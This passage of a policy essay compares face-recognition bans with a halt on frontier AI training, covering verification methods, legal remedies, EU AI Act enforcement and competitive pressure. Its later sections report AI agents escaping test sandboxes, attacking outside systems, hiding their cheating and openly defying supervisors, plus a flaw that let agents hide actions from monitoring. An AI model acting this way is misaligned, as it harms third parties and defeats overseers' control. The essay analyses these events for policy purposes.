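Intelligence agencies can look for a breach without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of its own inspectors. But AI development is harder to monitor than nuclear programmes because it leaves little physical trace apart from chips and data centres.

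### Why halting large runs may not be enough

Better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so Scher argues that a lasting halt has to cover research on methods and data as well as computing. If the requirement falls threefold each year, as the draft agreement assumes, a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, could then complete the run in two years.

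Stopping large training runs would slow the search for better methods only if that search also needed large runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate how much computing it took. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap at the roughly 10²¹ FLOP used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and eight H100s could repeat them in three and a half hours.

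These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models, so the true totals were higher, but researchers working under a cap would waste less computing. The computing needed to develop new ideas has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding ideas that needed almost none. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation of 2028 to need about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a halt at that level would hold back research as well as training.

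Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence that small experiments are not enough. They trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at various sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Together with a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, the transformer accounts for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their models were tiny, with at most 29 million weights, so the results for large models are extrapolations. Engineers in industry also report that many ideas that work well in small tests fail in large ones.

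*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts an extreme version of this into a formula. If T is training compute and A is the quality of the available methods, suppose a model's capability C is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once A is larger than T, better methods add nothing until somebody trains with more computing, so a training halt would also cap the benefits of secret research. But the same paper offers another explanation for what Gundlach's team found. Researchers may have developed methods that suit huge runs because companies kept paying for huge runs. If governments stopped those runs, researchers might look for methods that suit small ones, and nobody knows how much they would find.

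The two sets of findings are compatible. The transformer took few resources to invent, but its full advantage appeared only in large models. A small secret laboratory could therefore develop promising ideas without being able to tell which would work in large models. The risk to the halt would grow the longer it lasted, particularly if somebody found good methods for small machines.

### Checking limits on research

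Scher does not settle which research governments should forbid, but lists 28 ways in which they could check.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring of work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from staff; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in ability; controlled workplaces |
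| Declared chips (5) | Review of training code for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; review of training data; detection of forbidden experiments; chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of know-how (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing methods and data |

Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all three in the last row, are meant to prevent breaches rather than detect them. Some of the others are already used in other fields. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. But no government uses any of the 28 to enforce a ban on AI research.

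Reviewing training code looks especially useful because it could catch a small secret laboratory at the point where it needs a large machine. Inspectors would read the code for every sizeable run on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had published before the halt. Finding one would suggest that forbidden research had taken place somewhere. The review would miss a violator who also trained in secret, but doing so would require a hidden site large enough for training.

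Several of the other mechanisms would be intrusive, because governments would read researchers' files, watch their screens and decide what they may publish. The draft agreement would also forbid people to teach or fund prohibited research. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and is unsure how well the checks would work.

The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. To allow for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom may be critical. AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of the field. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall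 estimate of the number of relevant researchers.

Most researchers would probably obey a law. Scher's informal guess is that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A tenth of that effort could still produce a lot over ten years, and the people who carried on would be those most willing to hide their work.

### When AI does the research

Counting researchers makes sense only while people do most of the research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic's models suggests that AI already does some of it. If AI systems take over the rest, a violator would need a capable model and some unmonitored chips but hardly any experts. Fewer people would know about the breach, so whistleblowers and interviews would reveal less. Scher considers data centres unknown to inspectors the hardest problem, and expects them to matter even more if AI does the research.

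The methods for telling training apart from other work would also lose much of their value. A model designs experiments by answering questions, as it does for customers, so limits on connections between chips would not stop it. Inspectors would have to examine what the model reads and writes. AI companies already run software that scans conversations for attempts to build weapons, and could extend it to forbidden research. But they would have to prove to a foreign inspector that the software covered every conversation, including those of their own staff, without handing over customers' private messages.

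AI software could also help inspectors by reading a laboratory's code and reporting only suspected violations, so that no foreign official saw the rest. People would also have fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of a program than of a scientist. Inspectors would still need assurance that the reviewing software was competent and that nobody had tricked it.

When Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement in 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They therefore focused on training, and warned that controls would have to become more invasive if governments waited until models could automate research. Governments have now waited another year. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can automate research, some copies could run on fewer than 16 chips.

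## What can be done after a breach

Once investigators discover a breach, a court or regulator can order the offender to stop, try to repair the harm, or punish those responsible. An order to stop using face recognition is useful even years later because it prevents further searches, but an order to stop training a model works only if it comes before training ends.

### Remedies for unlawful face recognition

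An operator can switch off a face recognition system in a day. On 2 July 2026 Hungary's health minister, Zsolt Hegedűs, announced that hospitals had turned off the software that recognised staff arriving and leaving, according to Népszava's *Itt a vége, kikapcsolták az arcfelismerő rendszereket a magyarországi kórházakban* (2026). The cameras stayed up for security, so a later minister could probably restore the system just as quickly. A suspension can be too narrow, as in New Orleans, where officers kept getting tips from the camera network by phone and email.

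Regulators sometimes impose a suspension as a penalty. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, because its software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. This was in effect a use moratorium for one company. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell its suppliers to do the same.

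Deletion is harder once the offender has passed the data to someone else. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority found that police officers had used Clearview AI unlawfully, and ordered the police to ensure, as far as possible, that the company erased the pictures they had uploaded. The police had little control over files on the American company's servers.

A court can also exclude evidence obtained through a breach, which removes much of an officer's reason for breaking the rule. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would have kept information obtained in breach of it out of federal proceedings, but Congress has not passed the bill, which was first introduced in 2020. Without such a clause, American courts may well admit the evidence. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use drugs that police found after an arrest forbidden by state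 law, because the arrest had not violated the Constitution.

In January 2025, a trial judge in Cleveland excluded evidence from a murder case because police had obtained a search warrant without disclosing that they had relied on a Clearview match. Prosecutors appealed. The ruling was not based on a ban, and excluding evidence helps only people who are charged with a crime.

Damages have gone mainly to people whom police arrested by mistake. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000, more than four years after officers arrested him because of a false face recognition match. The city also agreed to stop making arrests based on face recognition alone. A person whom the software scans but correctly does not match probably never learns of the loss, which is hard to value in money. A law can avoid this problem by setting a fixed sum for each violation, as New York's bill on businesses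 would.

European regulators have imposed fines for much larger amounts. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €90 million in total over its database of Europeans' faces. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that EU law applies to it and does not appear to have paid.

All of these remedies exist in practice, but mostly for breaches of privacy or consumer law. The only remedy known to have followed the breaches in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans is the partial suspension in New Orleans.

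### When the police are the offender

Sweden's regulator also fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000. The fine was unusual, and weaker than it looks, because the money moves from one public budget to another and no officer pays any of it. It may still have worked by embarrassing the police. But a government with more to gain from the technology can refuse to prosecute, appoint a friendlier regulator or legalise the practice.

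Hungary's parliament chose the last of these. On 18 March 2025 it amended three acts within 24 hours and without public consultation. From 15 April, police had to ban assemblies that displayed homosexuality or gender transition to minors. The obvious target was the Budapest Pride march. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. Police could also use face recognition to identify suspects in any infraction, including jaywalking.

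Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues (2025), in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, make the fullest argument that this breaks EU law. They work for four digital and civil rights groups. They say police take a still image, usually from their own video of an assembly, and send it to the country's forensic institute, whose system compares the face with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of the five is the suspect.

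The AI Act prohibits this search only if it is for law enforcement, happens in real time and falls under none of the exceptions. The easiest condition for the rights groups to establish is that no exception applies, because attending a march is not among the listed crimes and the penalty is a fine, far below the Act's four-year threshold.

The government could argue that an infraction is not a criminal offence, so the police are not engaged in law enforcement as the Act defines it. Simon and colleagues reply that the EU's Court of Justice considers the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its label, and that Hungarian law applies the data protection rules for criminal matters to infractions. This seems persuasive, because otherwise a government could escape the prohibition by renaming offences.

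It is less certain that the searches happen in real time. Under the Commission's guidelines, a search counts as real-time unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left the scene. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that those guidelines are non-binding. Simon and colleagues also inferred from the legislation that officers could connect to the database during a march, and had asked the police to confirm this. If officers searched the footage a day later, the prohibition would not apply.

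Their human rights argument does not depend on the delay. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights held that using face recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester violated the right to private life. EU judges must read the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights in line with such rulings.

### What the Commission did about Hungary

The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a member state, but it cannot send inspectors to switch off the state's software. It first sends the government a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the case to the Court of Justice. Fines usually require a second judgment, after the government has ignored the first.

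Brando Benifei, an MEP who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the Hungarian plan was illegal and would be the first big test of the Act. The Commission was more cautious and said the plan's legality depended on whether police used the technology live or afterwards. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier also said it would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to Heise's *Pride parades*.

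Six months after the vote, rights groups were still asking the European Commission to start infringement proceedings. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), dated 30 September, called for them before a Pride march in the city of Pécs. In 2026 the website TrueQueer quoted the Commission as "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities". The Commission does not appear to have opened a case over face recognition.

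An older case suggests how long a ruling might have taken. Hungary passed the child protection law behind the assembly ban in 2021, and the Court of Justice ruled in April 2026 that its key provision violated EU law, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). During a delay that long, police could use face recognition at many marches.

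Hungarian courts could act faster. Police banned one march on 26 May 2025, and the supreme court overturned the decision five days later, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). About 250,000 people also ignored the law by attending Budapest Pride that summer, and police did not intervene, as Robson (2026) reports in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*. It is unclear whether police ever ran a face search on them. If they did not, Hungary had a law permitting a breach of the AI Act but may never have committed one, since the Act prohibits the use of the technology.

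Voters brought the biggest change by replacing Viktor Orbán's government in 2026. On 4 June prosecutors announced that they had dropped charges against a mayor and an activist who had helped organise the 2025 events, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026). That month's Budapest Pride took place without restrictions. In October parliament repealed the child protection law's ban on portraying or promoting homosexuality.

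The power to use face recognition has had less attention. In June, rights groups said it was still in force. They asked parliament to restore the earlier, narrower rules and then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. XpatLoop's *NGOs Call for Repeal of Laws that Prevent Pride Parades in Hungary* (2026) quotes them as saying the power was "clearly" meant to deter people from attending. Robson's account of the October vote does not mention the power, so the police may still have it.

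EU funding may have helped too. Shortly after the vote, Hungary announced that the EU had agreed to release €4.2 billion in frozen funds. The dispute over the funds concerned the rule of law in general, and nobody has shown that face recognition played a part. Withholding billions puts more pressure on a state than most fines do, but it works only on governments that receive the money.

### Why a training run is different

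The 90-day training run in the earlier calculation would end before most regulators had moved beyond sending letters, and the trained model would remain as a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which somebody could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

A court can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Everalbum had little to gain from hiding a copy, but a developer that had broken a training halt would have much more, and an inspector cannot prove that no copy exists.

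Even if the model were completely deleted, the staff would still know how they built it. A court could forbid them to publish this knowledge, but they would remember which methods had worked at full size, so a second attempt would probably be cheaper.

| When authorities learn of the project | What they can still do | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Withhold chips or electricity; refuse permission | Small experiments already completed |
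| During the run | Shut down the site; seize the chips and partly trained weights | Hidden copies of earlier versions; lessons from the run so far |
| After the run, with the weights in one place | Seize the weights; forbid anyone to run them | What the staff know |
| After theft or publication of the weights | Prosecute those responsible; limit large-scale use | Copies on other people's computers |
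| After others learn the method | Restrict further training everywhere | The knowledge itself |

Misuse of face recognition can also do permanent damage. Nobody can give back the days an innocent person spends in jail, and someone whose face template leaks cannot change their face. But even a late remedy limits the total harm, because the harm accumulates with each search. With a dangerous model, most of the harm could follow from a single completed training run.

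### Punishing developers and stopping them

A fine deters a company only if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by breaking the rule. If G is the gain, F the fine and q the probability that the authorities catch the company and make it pay, the condition is:

q × F > G

For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine is €600 million. At a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is €300 million. If the company thinks a lead over its competitors is worth €1 billion, it will treat the fine as a business cost. A 7% fine would raise the expected penalty to €700 million, still too little to deter the company.

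Prison terms, which the Sanders-Casar bill would introduce, might do more than fines to deter the individuals who decide whether to breach a halt. But if the halt is meant to prevent a catastrophe, punishment afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention. No fine would compensate the victims, and a state might be unable to collect it.

Prevention requires acting before or during the training run. A government could require a licence for large runs, have cloud providers refuse unlicensed customers, and let a judge order a shutdown within hours. Every lawful developer would then have to show in advance that it is following the rules. That burden would be excessive for shops with cameras, because officials would have to vet thousands of owners to prevent fairly limited harms. It is easier to defend for a dozen companies whose mistakes might be irreversible.

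These measures also assume that the developer is within the government's jurisdiction. If another country commits the breach, a government can publish its evidence, impose sanctions, withhold chips or threaten force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.

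Such an attack could destroy a training run that no court could stop. It could also start a war, and the attacker would need to know where and when to strike. Striking a data centre after somebody has copied the weights elsewhere would achieve little. The EU had remedies against Hungary, though slow ones, because Hungary had accepted a common court and wanted EU money. The United States and China have no such ties to each other, so a halt that included both would need its remedies written into the agreement from the start.

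### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had hacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. The models escaped a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software, then reached the internet. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems.

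Axios reports that more than a thousand agents took part. This is consistent with the involvement of two models, since a developer can run many copies of one model at once. The agents were looking for answers to the exercise OpenAI had set them. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions.

Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that it had also failed to contain a model that summer. During testing, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

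### The EU's powers and the research exemption

On 2 August 2026, days after the disclosure, the EU's AI Office gained powers to respond. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, request access to the models and evaluate them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. Withdrawal would end lawful sales in Europe, but the developer would keep the weights and could still use them elsewhere.

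The unit that does the evaluations has 36 staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which would be roughly 140 for each EU evaluator. The unit can hire outside experts and make companies do much of the paperwork, but it could hardly watch several training runs at once.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

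On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, longer than the 90-day training run.

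The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its release, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The text gives this reading some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though its drafters probably meant planned trials rather than accidental ones.

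Much may depend on which models were involved. If Sol was already on sale in Europe when OpenAI ran the test, the company can hardly rely on an exemption for work before release. It would have a stronger argument for a model that no customer had yet used.

The breadth of the exemption matters for a development moratorium because training is development that happens before release. If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think, the AI Office can do little about a dangerous training run until the developer offers the model to customers. In that case, the EU would need a new law to enforce a training halt.

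### The argument for restricting only uses

Many critics of a training halt think governments should regulate how people use AI models and leave their development alone. The same model can summarise a contract, plan a lesson or write a fraudulent email, so limiting training to prevent the fraud also blocks the legitimate uses.

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 open letter, emphasises the benefits that a halt would delay. It predicts that AI will help with drug development, diagnosis, weather forecasting and education, and argues that large systems will also have benefits nobody can foresee. The loss would be whatever the next generation of models could have added, which is hard to estimate but could be large.

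Brookings also doubted that a halt would be lawful or enforceable in the United States. No federal or state body had clear authority to impose one, and developers could argue that the First Amendment protects training on lawfully obtained data. Near the end of the six months, people would disagree about whether to extend, lift or replace the halt, which would make it hard for companies to plan.

The commentary is less convincing when it claims that breaches would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. It describes computing power as readily accessible, which is true of the few chips a small experiment needs but not of the 32,000 in the earlier example.

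Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most defences belong outside the model, for example in email filters, because the information that makes an act harmful is found there. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach malware to it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they added that trying to keep powerful AI from most people would concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile.

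California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a related reason in 2024 for vetoing SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He objected that it took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

This approach suits face recognition well because an identifiable agency does the harm, each act affects a limited number of people, and a court can stop the next one. It is weaker where one act could kill thousands of people or where nobody can find the user in time. There is no filter for a new pathogen comparable to the ones that can catch bad emails.

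### When limits on capability are justified

Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell address these harder cases in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They accept that restricting a capability usually prevents more legitimate use than misuse. They think a restriction is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted intervention is available. Their options range from filtering a model's output and limiting who may use it to controlling the resources needed to build it. A training halt is at the far end of that range and is among the least targeted options.

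Their framework is about people who misuse AI, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. No customer misused a product either, so a law that applied only to customers would not have covered the break-in. This is a reason not to rely on rules for users. Ordinary hacking laws are also a poor fit, because they generally require that somebody intended the intrusion.

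But the damage happened while OpenAI was running the models, not while it was training them. A government could treat internal testing as a use and require secure containment, outside checks and prompt reports of any escape. This is the better first response under Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, because it targets the failure directly. Hardly any government has tried strict containment rules, so nobody has yet shown that they would be insufficient.

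A training halt that began after the incident would not have removed the risk, since OpenAI could have kept testing the models it already had. A halt that began a year or two earlier might have prevented the incident by keeping the models from being built. It would also have prevented everything else the models do, which is a lot to give up to avoid the theft of some test answers.

The harm in this case was modest by the standards of those who want a halt, and it is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The agents' combination of abilities should worry regulators more. They found an unknown flaw, coordinated in large numbers and concealed their actions, all in pursuit of a trivial goal. If more capable models kept escaping from environments that outside experts had approved, containment would no longer be a sufficient alternative to limiting capability, and the argument for such limits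 would become much stronger.

Large fines for accidents during safety tests, such as the exercise OpenAI was running, could also lead companies to run fewer tests. A regulator could reduce that risk by making the tests compulsory and by penalising weak containment or late reporting more heavily than an escape that the developer reports at once.

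## What competition does to each kind

A city that suspends face recognition comes under pressure mostly from local police and voters who may blame the suspension for unsolved crimes. A company or country that stops developing AI also has to worry about rivals that continue developing it.

### The reversals of 2022

Virginia approved a prohibition on local police use of face recognition in 2021 and dropped it a year later. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported in May that the change was due to take effect in July. To reassure supporters of the prohibition, legislators had proposed making the state police a "resource" for local forces, though the state police would not have managed local use or run the searches, according to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*. Biometric Update's *Studies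 show US police facial recognition use is advancing* reports that a director in Virginia's public defender's office and two co-writers later concluded that the new law failed to "properly account for the harms" of the technology.

In New Orleans the pressure came from a rise in killings. The city's ban dated from December 2020. Homicide reports in the two years to May 2022 were 67% higher than in the previous two years, and Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, asked the council to repeal the ban. In July the council voted to let officers request searches from the state's fusion centre for crimes including murder, rape, carjacking and purse snatching.

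The council had no evidence that the searches would help. Coda Story, an online magazine, reports that a police official told the hearing he did not know how often officers had used face recognition before the ban or whether it had led to any arrests. Lesli Harris, a councilmember who voted against the change, pointed out that the police had no data showing it worked. The later record supports her doubts, since the lawful searches that began in October 2022 are known to have helped with only one arrest.

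The ban is also a poor explanation for the killings. The US murder rate rose in 2021 to its highest level in nearly 25 years. In 2022 murders fell in San Francisco and Oakland, which both kept their bans, while by November they were up nearly 30% in New Orleans. But a council member who keeps a ban while murders are rising takes a political risk, whether or not the ban contributed to the rise.

Companies that sell the software lobbied too. Dave lists their increased lobbying, along with crime, as a reason bans were under threat, and Albert Fox Cahn of S.T.O.P. described vendors pitching surveillance systems to officials who wanted to calm the public. Neither account shows that lobbying decided the vote in Virginia or New Orleans.

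Elsewhere, politicians yielded to pressure without repealing their bans. Vermont amended its near-total ban in 2021 to let police use face recognition to investigate child sex crimes. San Francisco's supervisors kept their ban, but in September 2022 they approved a 15-month trial that let police watch live video from private security cameras. In a poll around that time, about 65% of the city's voters said they felt less safe than in 2019.

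### Whether bans have grown again

Biometric Update counted 17 full or partial local bans in May 2022, fewer than its earlier figures imply for 2021 and fewer than the Security Industry Association counted in 2024. Nothing suggests a wave of repeals in early 2022, so the gaps probably reflect different definitions, and the number seems to have stayed near 20. The newer campaigns, such as those in New York City and Syracuse, mostly concern shops and landlords.

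Domestic pressure can also work against the technology. Detroit has no ban, but three people sued the city after face recognition misidentified them. Its police used the software nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. The lawsuits and the stricter policies that followed reduced the use of face recognition about as much as many bans could be expected to.

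### What bans cost the police

A ban could make crimes harder to solve and encourage people to commit more of them. Researchers have studied both effects, with different results.

Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that clearance rates fell after full bans, by a similar amount across races and genders. A clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arresting someone. The fall was statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but it may still be small. Most bans date from 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder disrupted policing, especially in the large liberal cities that passed them, so any estimate for those years depends on how well the comparison cities match.

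Kim and Joo say the uniform fall challenges assumptions about bias in the technology. That seems too strong, because clearance rates measure whether police solved a case and are weak evidence of how often the software picks out an innocent person, or who that person tends to be.

*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, examines whether bans on face recognition led to more crime. It covers 293 Massachusetts cities and towns from 2017 to 2023, eight of which banned face recognition between June 2019 and December 2021. Its method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without the bans, crime would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If crime rose by five incidents in the places with bans and by three elsewhere, the method would attribute the extra two to the bans.

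| Crime | Estimated change after a ban | 95% confidence interval | Average across the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All property crime | +2.0 | −11.8 to +15.8 | About 116 |
| Vandalism | +4.2 | −0.7 to +9.2 | 27.8 |
| Vehicle theft | −0.4 | −1.4 to +0.5 | 8.0 |
| Robbery | 0.0 | −1.1 to +1.0 | 3.3 |
| Aggravated assault | −1.1 | −5.1 to +3.0 | 15.8 |

All figures are monthly incidents per 100,000 residents. The average for all property crime is the sum of the separate offences in the data.

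Only the rise in vandalism was statistically significant, and only at the looser 10% level. Taliaferro tested 12 outcomes, so about one would be expected to reach that level by chance. The intervals are also wide. The interval for all property crime includes both a fall of about a tenth and a rise of about a seventh, and either would matter to a city council.

Taliaferro also compared crime just before and just after bans in 14 cities across the country. In the three days after a ban, vandalism seemed to rise, but over 30 days it seemed to fall while robbery rose. These results are weak evidence for any effect because they change direction with the length of the window.

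A more basic problem is that some of the bans may have changed nothing. Records obtained by the ACLU show that police in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville asked the state for face searches before their bans, but show no requests from the other four cities. Boston's ordinance still lets police receive results from another agency. If officers in half the cities never used the software and some in the rest could still get its results, the study would find little effect even if face recognition prevented a good deal of crime. Taliaferro concludes that police should stop using the technology until there is better evidence, but that conclusion depends mainly on its social harms, because the crime figures are too imprecise to show much.

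*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) studied adoption instead of bans. It used a much larger sample, following 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and comparing those that had begun using face recognition with those that had not yet. Felony violence and homicide fell after police adopted it, particularly in the early adopters, and the study found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. But cities choose when to buy the software, and a police force that buys it may also be hiring detectives or installing cameras, which could reduce violence by themselves.

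Together, the studies suggest that a ban may make some crimes harder to solve, but its effect on the number of crimes remains unclear. None of them shows a city losing much to its neighbours. Taliaferro considers whether a ban could cause such a loss by drawing in offenders who want to avoid face recognition. But offenders would have to know which police forces use it, and many forces have kept that quiet.

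### OpenAI's two pauses

Companies that develop AI have much more direct competitors. In 2026 OpenAI nevertheless halted some of its most advanced training twice.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 18 August | 25 September |
| Cause | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September |
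| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | Up to 11 days for the affected run, about six for the rest |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the first pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards while staff did smaller ones. Many other jobs involving Astra also waited until they met stricter security rules. The company admitted "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

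*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. In September, an agent doing a search exercise with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the software that filters internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later widened the pause.

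OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with no internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared more than three weeks later, on 23 October. In a trial review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

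The pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop its most advanced training within days and resume it without collapsing. They are much weaker evidence about a long compulsory halt, because OpenAI chose what to stop and decided for itself when the problem was solved. The security work was also in its own interest, since an agent that attacks other companies exposes OpenAI to lawsuits and regulatory action.

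OpenAI also lost little ground by pausing. A competitor six months behind could gain at most two weeks from the first pause, about a thirteenth of OpenAI's lead, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September anyway. A five-year halt would last 130 times as long as that first pause. In that time a company might lose its lead, its staff and the investors who pay for its data centres, and no developer is known to have accepted that.

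### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026. According to the revised policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

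In June Anthropic called for a global pause. A company can want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone without contradicting itself.

Anthropic's reason has some force, because if the most careful developer stops, a less careful one will build the next frontier model. But the same reasoning would excuse any developer from stopping while one careless competitor remained, and most developers probably consider themselves more careful than the rest. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to, and it did so without waiting for anyone else.

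Competition may even have encouraged the August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom called it a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The headline suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic also compete over which looks more responsible. A reputation for caution can attract staff and reassure governments, which is a reason to pause for two weeks but is unlikely to outweigh losing the lead.

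### A game between two countries

Governments face the same choice as the companies, with national power at stake. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this choice as a game between a leading country and a follower. Each can pause or advance its AI programme, and its payoff depends on what both countries do. In each cell of the table, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
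|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
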